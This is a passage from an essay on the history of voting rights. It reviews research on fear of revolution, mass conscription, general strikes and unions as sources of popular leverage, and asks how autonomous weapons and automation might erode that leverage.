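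The basic model also assumes that elites can't take the vote back once they have granted it (later chapters of the book allow for coups). Acemoglu and Robinson give reasons why this would be hard. After the Reform Act of 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals built national networks of clubs and organizers to win over the new voters. These networks would have been useless without elections, so their builders had a reason to defend elections and were already organized to do it.

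Nineteenth-century elites could also expect another slump or lost war to bring the crowds back. The model can't show whether the vote would survive if the crowds lost their power for good.

### Evidence that unrest led to reform

In support of the theory, Acemoglu and Robinson quote the British prime minister, Earl Grey, who said when introducing his reform bill in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The previous two decades had been violent, with the Luddite riots of 1811–1816 and the rural Swing riots of 1830. Reform stalled in the 1850s, when the House of Commons saw no need for it. It revived after a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, and the 1867 reform act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

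Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Grey's statements and finds errors in how they present the evidence. Even if they had read Grey correctly, his statements would prove little, because a minister trying to win over reluctant landowners has good reason to talk about revolution whether or not he expects one.

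Toke Aidt and Raphael Franck found a better test in the Swing riots, which took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, the last two under the old rules. They asked whether constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favored reform. Local hardship could have caused both the riots and the votes, so they used the riots' spread along existing roads to isolate their effect. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that without the riots, the two parties that favored reform would not have won a majority in the Commons, and reform would probably have stopped there.

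This is strong evidence that disorder mattered, but it doesn't quite match the bargain in the model. The riots worked by changing how existing voters voted. Few of the rioters can have gained the vote, because the act of 1832 raised the electorate only to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without it. The rioters also had little leverage as workers, because they were farm laborers and the threshing machines they smashed were taking their winter work.

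Aidt and Jensen tested the theory across Europe from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in other countries, because fear is hard to measure and a country's own riots may have the same causes as its reforms. They reasoned that rulers and rebels both learn from events in neighboring countries. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king heard of bloody clashes in Vienna and then Berlin, and on March 21 he offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace.

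Aidt and Jensen found that one more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. Odds 75% higher would raise a 10% chance of reform to about 16%. The relationship was stronger between countries that were close together or shared a language. It held after they allowed for income, education, urbanization, inequality, war and lasting differences between countries. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

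The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied 348 franchise extensions around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) and found that they were more common after unrest. He measured the threat by combining demonstrations, riots and strikes. In the 2011 version of their paper, Aidt and Jensen accept that the correlation is strong but point out that the same domestic political troubles could have caused both the unrest and the reforms.

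Kim (2007) studied strikes alone and linked them to suffrage reform in twelve Western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War. But Aidt and Jensen report that the link does not hold after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit all of them at once. So the statistical evidence that fear of revolution spread the vote is considerably better than the evidence that strikes did.

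The effect also seems to occur outside nineteenth-century Europe. Aidt and Leon studied sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, using droughts to isolate riots with causes outside politics. They estimate that these riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' review of the research for that year's prize, finds strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary falls in output and are more likely after large popular mobilizations.

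Rulers can also respond to unrest by tightening control. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated the risks of revolution and of a coup from factors such as a leader's health and experience and the state of the economy. They argue that leaders liberalize when the masses are the greater danger and become more autocratic when the danger comes from insiders. In an earlier article, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, they found that the choice between appeasing potential rebels and suppressing their freedom to organize depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Automation could affect this choice by changing a government's revenue and its means of repression at the same time.

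### Did elites choose democracy?

Unrest before a reform doesn't prove that elites granted the vote as a commitment. The economist Roger Congleton, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, objects that countries adopted liberal reforms through their existing constitutional procedures, that many reforms had no large revolt before them, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. The first objection is weak, since a frightened parliament can still follow its own rules. The other two suggest that fear of revolt is at most part of the explanation.

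Treisman (2020) tested the theory more stringently in *Democracy by mistake*. He examined 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that count as democratization under various definitions, and judged from historical accounts whether rulers had meant to share power and why. An episode would fit Acemoglu and Robinson's account if the poor mobilized over economic demands and received political rights, redistribution followed, the crowds dispersed, and the rich did not soon reverse these changes.

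Unrest was common, but few episodes met the other conditions. Probably 22% to 39% of cases, depending on how democratization is defined, fit at least one of the theories in which rulers deliberately choose democracy. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed in 67% to 85%. France's Louis-Philippe underestimated his opponents in 1848 and lost his throne, Augusto Pinochet called a vote in Chile that he expected to win, and Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that were meant to strengthen the Soviet system but undermined it. An earlier study of sixteen Western democratizations, which Treisman cites, found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted reform in only two and ambiguous evidence in three more.

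These figures rest on one scholar's reading of many histories. Treisman also examined only cases in which democracy emerged, so his study can't show whether rulers who kept power made fewer mistakes. And a ruler loses power through a mistake only if other people can take advantage of it. Louis-Philippe's misjudgment brought him down because rebels were ready to seize his palace. Treisman's evidence is therefore much stronger against the idea of a calculated bargain than against the importance of popular force.

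Russia offers a test of the bargain itself. In the 1860s the tsarist government created new bodies of local self-government in which peasants had some seats. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, compared the peasants' representation with the frequency of peasant unrest in the decade before the reform. They found less representation where unrest had been more frequent, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts for people who can often threaten revolt. But they also found that later patterns of redistribution did not fit the theory's central idea that representation commits elites to redistribute. This is at best a partial test, because the peasants got seats in a local assembly and not control of the state.

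### Explanations that don't need a revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within elites and pressure from the middle class probably all played a part. Parties sometimes gave the vote to people they hoped would support them, though they could not be sure they would. Lord Derby, the prime minister in 1867, called his government's reform bill "a leap in the dark".

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico propose that some members of the elite extend the vote because they want better government. A politician with $1 million to spend and 1,000 voters to please can give each of them favors worth $1,000. With a million voters, the favors shrink to $1 each, while a seawall protects a million people as well as it protects a thousand. A larger electorate therefore pushes politicians away from patronage and toward public goods. Elites who profit from economic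 growth may prefer this even if nobody is threatening them. The theory has little support as a general account. Treisman found that it probably fit only 1% to 2% of democratizations, and he reports that Przeworski found weak or no statistical evidence for either this theory or the idea that elites extended the vote to motivate soldiers.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels think Acemoglu and Robinson have the wrong groups in conflict. In their view, groups that are growing rich but lack political power push for democracy because they fear that the people who control the state will take their property. A manufacturer may worry less about poor voters than about a government of landowners who can tax or seize a business at will. *Inequality and Democratic Survival* (Ansell and Samuels 2015) extends the argument to whether democracies last. Ansell and Samuels think this depends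 on competition between economic elites, not on a struggle between the rich and a relatively poor median voter. They associate unequal landownership with the collapse of democracy.

On this account, representative government could spread where workers had little leverage, as long as some wealthy people needed protection from other wealthy people. The account gives less reason to expect universal suffrage. Manufacturers who want to restrain a landowning government need a parliament that can block taxes and confiscation, and they can have one without giving their workers the vote.

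## Mass armies, soldiers' consent and the vote

Armies give ordinary people leverage in two ways. A state at war may need millions of citizens to fight hard against a foreign enemy, and a ruler who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and police to obey at home. Most rich democracies gave up mass armies decades ago, which provides some evidence of what happens to the vote when elites no longer need most citizens to fight. No country has yet replaced the soldiers and police who would have to confront protesters.

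### Why armies grew and shrank

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term military participation ratio for the share of a population that a state uses for military purposes. He argued in the 1950s that societies tend to become more equal when this ratio is high, because rulers need the cooperation of the people they arm. In a country of 10 million, a ruler can fill an army of 100,000 (a ratio of 1%) with mercenaries and men too poor to refuse. To raise an army of a million (10%), the ruler has to recruit from most of society.

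Large states could not reach ratios that high until the nineteenth century. An army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land, so a force of millions would soon have starved. Railroads removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command armies of that size. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The average share of the population under arms stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% for three centuries, then rose to 3.4% in the twentieth.

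Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in the share of the population under arms after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. The share rose by about two percentage points after 1859, when France first made major use of railroads in a war. It fell by roughly as much after 1970, about when cruise missiles became practical and armies could strike accurately from a distance. The evidence is better for railroads than for missiles, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

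Mass armies also changed who had to serve. States drafted millions of soldiers because paying them a market wage would have required crippling taxes. In most of Europe, richer men could buy a substitute or claim an exemption until late in the nineteenth century, when governments began to end these options.

### Paying soldiers with the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) explains why elites might give conscripts the vote. Officers can make a man serve but can't easily tell how hard he is fighting. Elites can give him a reason to fight by promising to share their income with people like him. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites will be tempted to break the promise once the danger has passed. If they break it, soldiers won't fight in the next war and the country will lose.

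The promises elites can credibly make depend on when they expect another war. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that another war is fairly likely just after one ends and less likely once peace has settled. Elites would have to grant the vote soon after the war, while they still fear the next one, but they would have to pay benefits every year, including the safe years when they have least reason to pay.

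Suppose the chance of war is 50% in the year after a war and 10% in each later year, and elites value next year's income at 90% of this year's. Soldiers will fight only if elites promise them as much redistribution as a democracy would vote for, which would cost elites 25% of their income. Elites then keep the promise only if breaking it would cost them more than 25% of their expected income over time.

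| Share of income that elites would lose through defeat | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of breaking a promise just after a war | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Expected cost of breaking a promise in settled peace | 13% | 21% | 30% |
| What soldiers get | Nothing | The vote | Benefits without the vote |

So the theory predicts that elites will extend the vote where the foreign threat is moderate. Ticchi and Vindigni put Britain and the United States in this group because the sea protected them. They think that Prussia, and later Germany, faced such a serious threat that its rulers could motivate soldiers with social reforms alone, and that Latin American and African elites fought only limited wars and conceded little.

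This fits the broad pattern, but Ticchi and Vindigni judge the level of threat from geography and history rather than measuring it. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the same German welfare state to the strength of Germany's labor movement. France is also hard to explain, because it had at least as much to fear from Germany as Germany had from France, yet all Frenchmen could vote decades before 1914. Like Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, the theory assumes that elites can't take the vote back.

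### How well the timing fits

The First World War is the best case for the theory. Britain mobilized 6.2 million men, about 13% of its population, and France and Germany each drafted roughly 20%. Britain's 1918 reform raised the electorate from 8 million to 21 million, or about three-quarters of adults. The reform explicitly tied the vote to military service by letting men who had served vote at 19 instead of 21 and barring conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In 1917, the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war. President Woodrow Wilson told the US Senate in September 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war.

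But several countries that stayed out of the war extended the vote at about the same time. Ticchi and Vindigni date universal suffrage to 1915 in Denmark and Norway, 1918 in Sweden and 1919 in the Netherlands. Fear of revolution may better explain the Swedish and Dutch reforms, because the German and Austrian monarchies had just collapsed. War work also doesn't explain well which women got the vote. Britain's 1918 act left out women under 30, including many who had made munitions, and French women didn't get the vote until the Second World War.

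Earlier reforms fit this explanation even less well. Britain extended the vote three times in the nineteenth century without conscription, and Ticchi and Vindigni themselves attribute those reforms to fear of revolution and conflict within the elite. The statistical evidence is mixed. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform, but Przeworski found little or no evidence that elites extended the vote to motivate soldiers.

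The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam. Campaigners had argued since 1942, when Congress lowered the draft age to 18, that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, but the far larger mobilization of the Second World War had not changed the national voting age. The Vietnam draft probably helped their campaign, but Britain and Canada lowered their voting ages to 18 in 1969 and 1970, when neither had a draft.

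### War and taxes on the rich

If the vote gives a majority power over the rich, taxes on the rich should have risen as the vote spread. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) tested this with two centuries of data on top income tax rates in twenty countries. After a mass mobilization for war, the top rate was 15 to 17 percentage points higher. Universal male suffrage had no such effect, with estimates ranging from a fall of about five points to a rise of less than two. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) found much the same for inheritance taxes, which even a state with few officials can collect, so weak administration doesn't explain why early democracies taxed the rich lightly.

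Between 1913 and 1920, the top tax rate rose from 4% to 63% in countries that mobilized for the First World War and from 10% to 17% in those that did not, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, the law professor Daniel Hemel's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book. In Britain, taxes of all kinds took 8% of a £10,000 income in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918, while their share of a £100 income rose only from 5.4% to 9.9%.

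Scheve and Stasavage think the wars made a new argument about fairness persuasive: if the state conscripted poor men's lives, it should also conscript rich men's wealth. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. Hemel suggests that bargaining power may matter more. Armies needed more young men than the rich could supply, so everyone else could demand more in return. On Hemel's account, people lost this power when armies stopped needing so many of them. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, another argument about fairness might still persuade voters.

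Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, matched the home addresses of 839,626 soldiers who died in the First World War to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. Members of parliament from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, especially Conservatives, who usually opposed them. Britain had no conscription in those years, so this is some evidence that representatives respond to aggrieved voters who no longer have military leverage. But these voters could still strike, and Tchaouchev doesn't rule out that the need to repay war debts also raised taxes.

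Elections may also have led mobilization to raise taxes on the rich by more. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two tests, mobilization raised top tax rates by about 23 points more in countries with competitive elections than in other countries, where it had almost no effect. In the other test, the difference was only six points and could be due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when they lack the economic resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds much smaller tax increases in countries where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments wanted owners to rebuild it.

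### What happened when conscription ended

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France, Italy and Spain followed after the Cold War, and Germany suspended its draft in 2011. None of them went back to a restricted franchise, although the vote should have weakened if it depended on elites' need for soldiers. In the United States, laws that bar people convicted of serious crimes from voting came to exclude more people as the prisons filled, but 18-year-olds can still vote more than fifty years after the last draft.

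Taxes on the richest did fall, but not in step with conscription. Hemel notes that the top American rate stayed above 90% for a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% as the country was sending more troops to Vietnam. It stayed at 70% for eight years after the draft ended, before dropping to 50% in 1982 and 28% in 1988. Britain's top rate on earnings was 83% in the mid-1970s, about fifteen years after conscription ended, and fell to 60% in 1979 and 40% in 1988. Germany cut its top rate from 53% to 42% between 1999 and 2005, while it was still drafting young men.

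A slower link is still possible. Scheve and Stasavage attribute high taxes to mass wars, but people sacrifice much less under a peacetime draft. They found that appeals to equal sacrifice faded from political debate after the world wars, which left supporters of high taxes with weaker arguments. They also found no correlation between opening borders to capital and lower top rates of personal income tax. In the Stanford News Service interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said he did not expect a return to the old rates, because drones and professional soldiers were more likely than mass armies to fight future wars.

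This history is a serious problem for the claim that votes need military backing of this kind. Elites in these countries lost one of their main reasons to share power, yet elections kept removing governments. The history fits better with a milder version of the claim, in which people keep the vote but get less from the rich with it, although high taxes lasted for decades after the wars that produced them. It can't show what would happen if people lost all their leverage at once, because these governments still needed citizens as workers and taxpayers, and they still needed police.

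### Soldiers and police who refuse

An army too small to fight a world war may still be large enough to clear protesters from a square, if its soldiers obey. In April 1961, French generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle's plans for Algerian independence. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. The conscripts had leverage because the generals needed them to carry out the revolt.

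Mass protest often works by producing refusals like these. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. They argue that soldiers are less willing to shoot unarmed people, and can change sides more safely when the protesters are not trying to kill them. Violence against peaceful crowds can also turn a government's other supporters against it.

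Military defections seem to matter a great deal. Nepstad (2016), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, cites a later finding by Chenoweth and Stephan that campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed if the military defects. This is probably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that at most about 2% of campaigns without a defection could succeed. Multiplying the odds by 46 would raise a 10% chance of success to about 84%.

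Part of this relationship may run the other way, because soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing. They may also have aims of their own. Egypt's army removed a president in 2011 and an elected one in 2013, both times amid huge protests. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth questions whether the crowds really compelled the army to act. Soldiers can refuse to defend an election as well as a dictator, so their consent protects elections only if enough of them think elections should be defended. Some South Korean troops, for example, were slow to enforce martial law in December 2024.

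Protest has also become less effective. Chenoweth told Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* that about half of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded over the previous century, but only 33% in the most recent eight years, in preliminary data through 2017. Violent campaigns did worse, and only 8% have succeeded since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Nonviolent campaigns became less successful even though the 2010s saw more of them than any earlier decade. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, attributes their lower success rate to shrewder governments and to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and only 1.3% in the 2000s, in Peace Magazine's summary of her figures. Rulers were therefore getting better at surviving protest while they still relied on human soldiers and police.

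### What autonomous weapons would change

Cruise missiles made mass armies less useful, but governments still need people to arrest a strike leader or hold a parliament building. Machines that could do such work without a human deciding each step would leave fewer people able to stop a crackdown by refusing to take part. Suppose a crackdown needs ten battalion commanders, each 80% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to two, the chance rises to 64%. In practice, officers watch one another, so one refusal can set off others. A ruler with only two posts to fill can also choose the most loyal candidates.

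The engineers and companies that supply drones with fuel, repairs, communications and software would still have leverage, because they could shut a force down. Like the technicians at the automated port, they might use this leverage for themselves, or even to seize power. Ordinary citizens would be less likely to find a relative or neighbor in the ranks facing them.

No army was close to replacing its soldiers with machines in late 2026. The American armed forces still had more than a million people on active duty, and human commanders gave the orders. But the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. It was meant to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo of November 30 reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command is for fighting wars,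 so its importance for elections depends on whether similar machines later replace the police and soldiers who deal with crowds at home. That job is harder than hitting a target, because a machine would have to tell a protester from a bystander and make an arrest without starting a riot, unless its owner didn't care how many people it hurt.

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons after thirteen years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks fall under a UN convention on weapons used in armed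 conflict, which excludes riots and similar disturbances inside a country. Even a binding agreement under that convention might therefore leave a government free to use autonomous weapons against its own protesters, unless national law forbade it.

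## Strikes that won or defended elections

In the decades before the First World War, workers in several European countries went on strike for the vote. Belgian workers held four large strikes for it between 1891 and 1913, and the results differed greatly even though the demands were similar.

### Belgium's four strikes

Before 1893, a Belgian man had to pay a minimum amount of direct tax to vote, and only about 2% of the population qualified. In May 1891, more than 100,000 miners and other workers went on strike. After three weeks, parliament unanimously agreed to consider changing the constitution, according to Polasky's *The Democratic Socialism of Emile Vandervelde* (1995), a biography of a Belgian socialist leader.

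Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage on April 11, 1893, and the Workers' Party called a general strike. About 200,000 people stopped work, and troops and guards killed at least 13 of them. On April 17, party leaders promised a sympathetic deputy that they would end the strike in return for a compromise, which parliament passed the next day. Every man over 25 got a vote, but men with enough property, education or household wealth got one or two more. The electorate grew to more than 21% of the population, according to the Belgian Senate's *1893 à 1918*. In 1894, the socialists won 28 seats after expecting one or two.

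Parliament probably feared the disorder as well as the stoppage. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported at the time that workers had only partly obeyed the order to strike, but rioting had begun in the main cities. Miners cut telegraph lines and built barricades. Because the strikers were causing economic losses and disorder at once, it is hard to say how much of the result was due to labor leverage.

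In April 1902, about 300,000 people in Belgium struck for equal votes. Parliament voted the proposal down on April 18, and that evening the civil guard shot six demonstrators dead in Louvain. The Workers' Party called off the strike. It was larger than the successful strike of 1893, but may have failed because it asked the ruling Catholic Party to give up much more. In 1893, the Catholic Party could let workers vote and still win 68% of the seats with 53% of the votes. By 1902, its hold on power depended on the extra votes that some voters had. According to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Catholics' majority in the elections of 1896 and 1898 was only a few thousand votes out of more than two million, and would have disappeared under equal voting.

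The 1913 strike was the best organized. The party spent ten months preparing for it and told workers to save money. Some wealthy Liberals helped pay for it because they also wanted to end Catholic rule. About 350,000 people stopped work for ten days, mostly peacefully, and the government agreed to set up a commission that people expected to recommend ending the extra votes. Germany invaded the next year. All three main parties accepted equal votes for men soon after the armistice, and the law passed in May 1919. Belgian women did not get equal votes until 1948. The strike may have made the reform likely, but the war makes it impossible to know whether the government would have kept its word.

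### Finland and Sweden

In 1905, Finland was part of the Russian Empire, and only about 8% of Finns could vote. That autumn, a general strike spread across the empire, including Finland, and stopped the railways. The next year, Finland replaced its old assembly of four estates with a single elected chamber and became the first country in Europe to let women vote and stand for parliament, as Circolo Rosselli Milano's *Like Voting Rights?* recounts.

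No other strike expanded voting rights so much so quickly, but the Finns faced an unusually weak opponent. The tsar had just lost a war with Japan and faced strikes and mutinies across Russia. Many middle-class Finns also supported the strike as a protest against Russian rule, so workers did not face united opposition from Finnish elites. Finns kept the vote, but the tsar could still block the new parliament's laws and repeatedly dissolved it, so they could decide little by voting until the empire collapsed.

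In Sweden, rich taxpayers could each have up to 5,000 votes in choosing the upper chamber, and property rules kept most men from voting for the lower one. In May 1902, more than 100,000 workers struck for a few days while parliament debated reform. The strike was too short to cost owners much, and its main effect was probably to show how many people would turn out. In 1907, parliament first approved letting all men vote for the lower chamber, under a Conservative government that kept extra votes for the rich in the upper one. Collier and Mahoney (1995) argue in *Labor and Democratization* that labor agitation played an important part in this reform, but that the Conservatives also used it to weaken the Liberals.

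A month-long strike in Sweden in 1909, mainly over wages and lockouts, ended in defeat. Parliament had already approved a voting reform in 1907, though Circolo Rosselli Milano credits the strike with laying the groundwork for Swedish democracy. The upper chamber resisted equal voting until November 1918, when an economic crisis and mass protests made Conservatives fear that Sweden would follow Russia and Germany into revolution.

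### The strike that stopped the Kapp Putsch

Germany provides the clearest case of workers defending an elected government. On March 13, 1920, a naval brigade that the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Most army commanders refused to fight the rebels, and the elected ministers fled. The trade unions and the governing Social Democrats called a general strike, which as many as 12 million people joined. The strike shut down Berlin's trains, trams, gas and electricity, and Kapp gave up on March 17.

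Civil servants also helped to defeat Kapp. Senior officials in the ministries refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank refused to pay him money without a proper signature. He had seized Berlin on a Saturday, and these officials were already obstructing him before the strike took full effect on Monday. The strike made the city very hard to live in, but a ruler with enough soldiers and supplies might have waited for the strikers to run out of food. Because the officials refused to cooperate, Kapp could not govern even while he waited. The two effects are hard to separate, because the strike also showed wavering officials that Kapp was likely to lose.

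Both groups withheld their work, but the officials' refusal required far fewer people. Automation could therefore remove the two protections, mass strikes and officials' refusals, separately. If a government still needed a few hundred officials to approve payments and orders, they could refuse even if nobody worked in the factories. But a ruler could replace a few hundred officials much more easily than 12 million workers.

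The strike saved the republic but didn't give the strikers control of it. Some workers in the Ruhr coalfield took up arms and kept fighting for wider changes, and the restored government sent the army to crush them, including many troops who had been unwilling to fight Kapp.

In July 1932, German unions faced a similar choice and decided not to strike. Chancellor Franz von Papen had used a presidential emergency decree to remove the Social Democratic government of Prussia, Germany's largest state. More than five million Germans were out of work, and union leaders feared that employers would use them to replace strikers. Papen also had the backing of the president and the army, so a strike might have failed even at full employment. Still, this is one of the closest historical parallels to what automation might do, because the unions remained large and well organized but their members had become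 much easier to replace.

### How often workers were decisive

These strikes are a small part of the history of the vote. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John D. Stephens argued that the working class was the most consistently pro-democratic force in that history. They thought economic development spread democracy by weakening large landowners and bringing workers together in factories and cities, where they could organize. Workers rarely won without allies among small farmers or the middle class.

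Collier and Mahoney looked at the last step toward democracy in eleven European and Latin American countries, mostly before the 1930s, and found that workers often had little to do with it. They sorted the cases into four patterns, with France's and Denmark's reforms of 1848 listed separately from their later ones:

| What drove the reform | Workers' part | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict among elites or middle-class pressure, before a large working class existed | None | Switzerland and Denmark 1848, Chile 1874 |
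| Middle-class pressure | Usually small; many workers were indifferent or hostile | France 1848 and 1875, Argentina 1912, Spain 1931 |
| Politicians looking for new supporters | Small; labor leaders disagreed about whether to accept | England 1867 and 1884, Italy 1912, Uruguay 1919 |
| Labor parties working with other groups | Large | Norway 1898, Denmark 1915, Sweden 1918 |

In Spain, the Socialist party and its unions cooperated with the dictator Miguel Primo de Rivera and joined the campaign for a republic only when it was close to winning. Collier and Mahoney cite a historian who found that the riots and demonstrations of 1866 had little influence on Benjamin Disraeli, the main sponsor of Britain's 1867 reform bill. This finding weakens one of the examples Acemoglu and Robinson use to show that fear of revolution won the vote.

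The choice of countries and dates affects this result. Belgium and Finland, where strikes achieved most, are not among the eleven. Collier and Mahoney acknowledge that Britain would move into the last row if they dated its democracy from 1918 instead of the nineteenth century. But Switzerland alone shows that men could win the vote without strikes, since it had no industrial labor organizations in 1848.

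Workers mattered more when countries were trying to get rid of modern dictatorships. Collier and Mahoney studied seven transitions between 1976 and 1989, in Spain, Portugal, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay. In all seven, workers were an important part of the opposition and explicitly demanded democracy, and in some their protests helped make the dictatorship unable to govern. All seven countries had held elections before their dictatorships. So workers' leverage may matter more for regaining elections than for winning the vote in the first place.

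In *Capitalism and Democracy, Revisited* (Democracy and Autocracy, 2022), Huber and Stephens look back on their book and disagree about Latin America, where they think repression and the loss of industrial jobs had left unions too weak to play a major role, except arguably in Brazil. They also cite Haggard and Kaufman's finding that 40–45% of transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008 resulted from divisions among elites or pressure from abroad rather than pressure from below. In the same issue, two scholars of Asia argue that East Asian workers have not been the most consistent supporters of democracy.

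In the broadest comparison, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major protest movement against a government from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow when industrial workers dominated. The evidence that urban middle-class movements led to democracy was weaker, and peasant movements rarely did. The result for workers held up well when the researchers allowed for other explanations. An earlier version, *Who Revolt?*, also tried to allow for the possibility that movements arise where democracy is already likely.

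But this comparison is about who protested, not whether they stopped production. Dahlum and colleagues point out that industrial workers can coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. A group without jobs might be able to build similar organizations, though it could not strike.

The sociologist Adaner Usmani tried to measure leverage more directly in a study of dozens of countries over much of the modern period, which he describes in Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019). He measured the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where strikes can do the most damage. Countries became more democratic as this share rose, and strong landlord classes held democracy back. Usmani concludes, against Acemoglu and Robinson, that the poor won democracy through their power to disrupt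 the economy rather than through the threat of an occasional revolt. His measure is still indirect, because these industries also gathered people in large workplaces where parties could recruit them.

### Elections after the decline of strikes

If workers' leverage also protects elections, elections should have become less secure as strikes and unions declined. Average union membership in OECD countries fell from about 30% of employees in 1985 to 16% in 2018. Britain lost more than 29 million working days to strikes in 1979 and only 273,000 in 2018. Voters in these countries continued to remove governments throughout this period.

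This counts against the idea that elections need frequent strikes or large unions, but it is weaker evidence on whether they need workers who could strike. In Boix's terms, the prospect of a general strike after a coup adds to the cost of imposing a dictatorship, even if nobody has called one for fifty years. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, a major union federation called an indefinite general strike, although only about one worker in eight belonged to a union. Parliament had already voted to lift martial law within hours of the declaration, so the strike did not decide the outcome, but a president planning to hold on for weeks would have had to deal with it. Employers in all these countries also still needed nearly all their workers.

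A better test is whether democracy has weakened most where unions have. *Democracy's Morbid Symptoms* (2019) claims that it has. It groups the United States with Britain and Hungary, and blames the decline of organized labor for extreme inequality and the hollowing out of democratic politics. Hungary fits, since its government spent years tilting elections in its favor. But Estonia has one of the lowest rates of union membership in the OECD, at about 6%, and is still a strong democracy. New Zealand's unions lost about half their share of the workforce in the 1990s without similar damage to its elections. So weak unions alone don't bring democracy down, though they may make it easier for someone to do so.

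Elected governments caused some of this decline. The political scientist Adam Dean, writing in Democracy and Autocracy, found that new democracies in developing countries were more likely to succeed in opening their economies to trade in the 1980s and 1990s if they repressed unions. He thinks this repression later left those democracies less able to resist authoritarian populists. Voters there kept their legal power, but their governments had weakened the unions that helped protect it.

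### Unions as organizers of voters

Unions also help elections without striking, by getting people to vote and telling them which candidates support their interests. Most Danish workers could vote for the lower house from 1848, but they voted overwhelmingly for the Right until the 1880s. The Social Democratic party and workers' organizations then helped shift them to the left. In Sweden, socialists also needed a mass party and strong unions to bring new voters to the polls, according to *Rise of Swedish Social Democracy*.

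American evidence suggests that this work still has an effect. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), by James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson, compares neighboring counties on either side of state borders to study right-to-work laws, which let workers in unionized workplaces avoid paying union fees. After a state passed such a law, turnout fell by two to three percentage points and the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points. These laws weaken unions' finances without making workers easier to replace, so the study mostly shows how unions affect elections as organizations.

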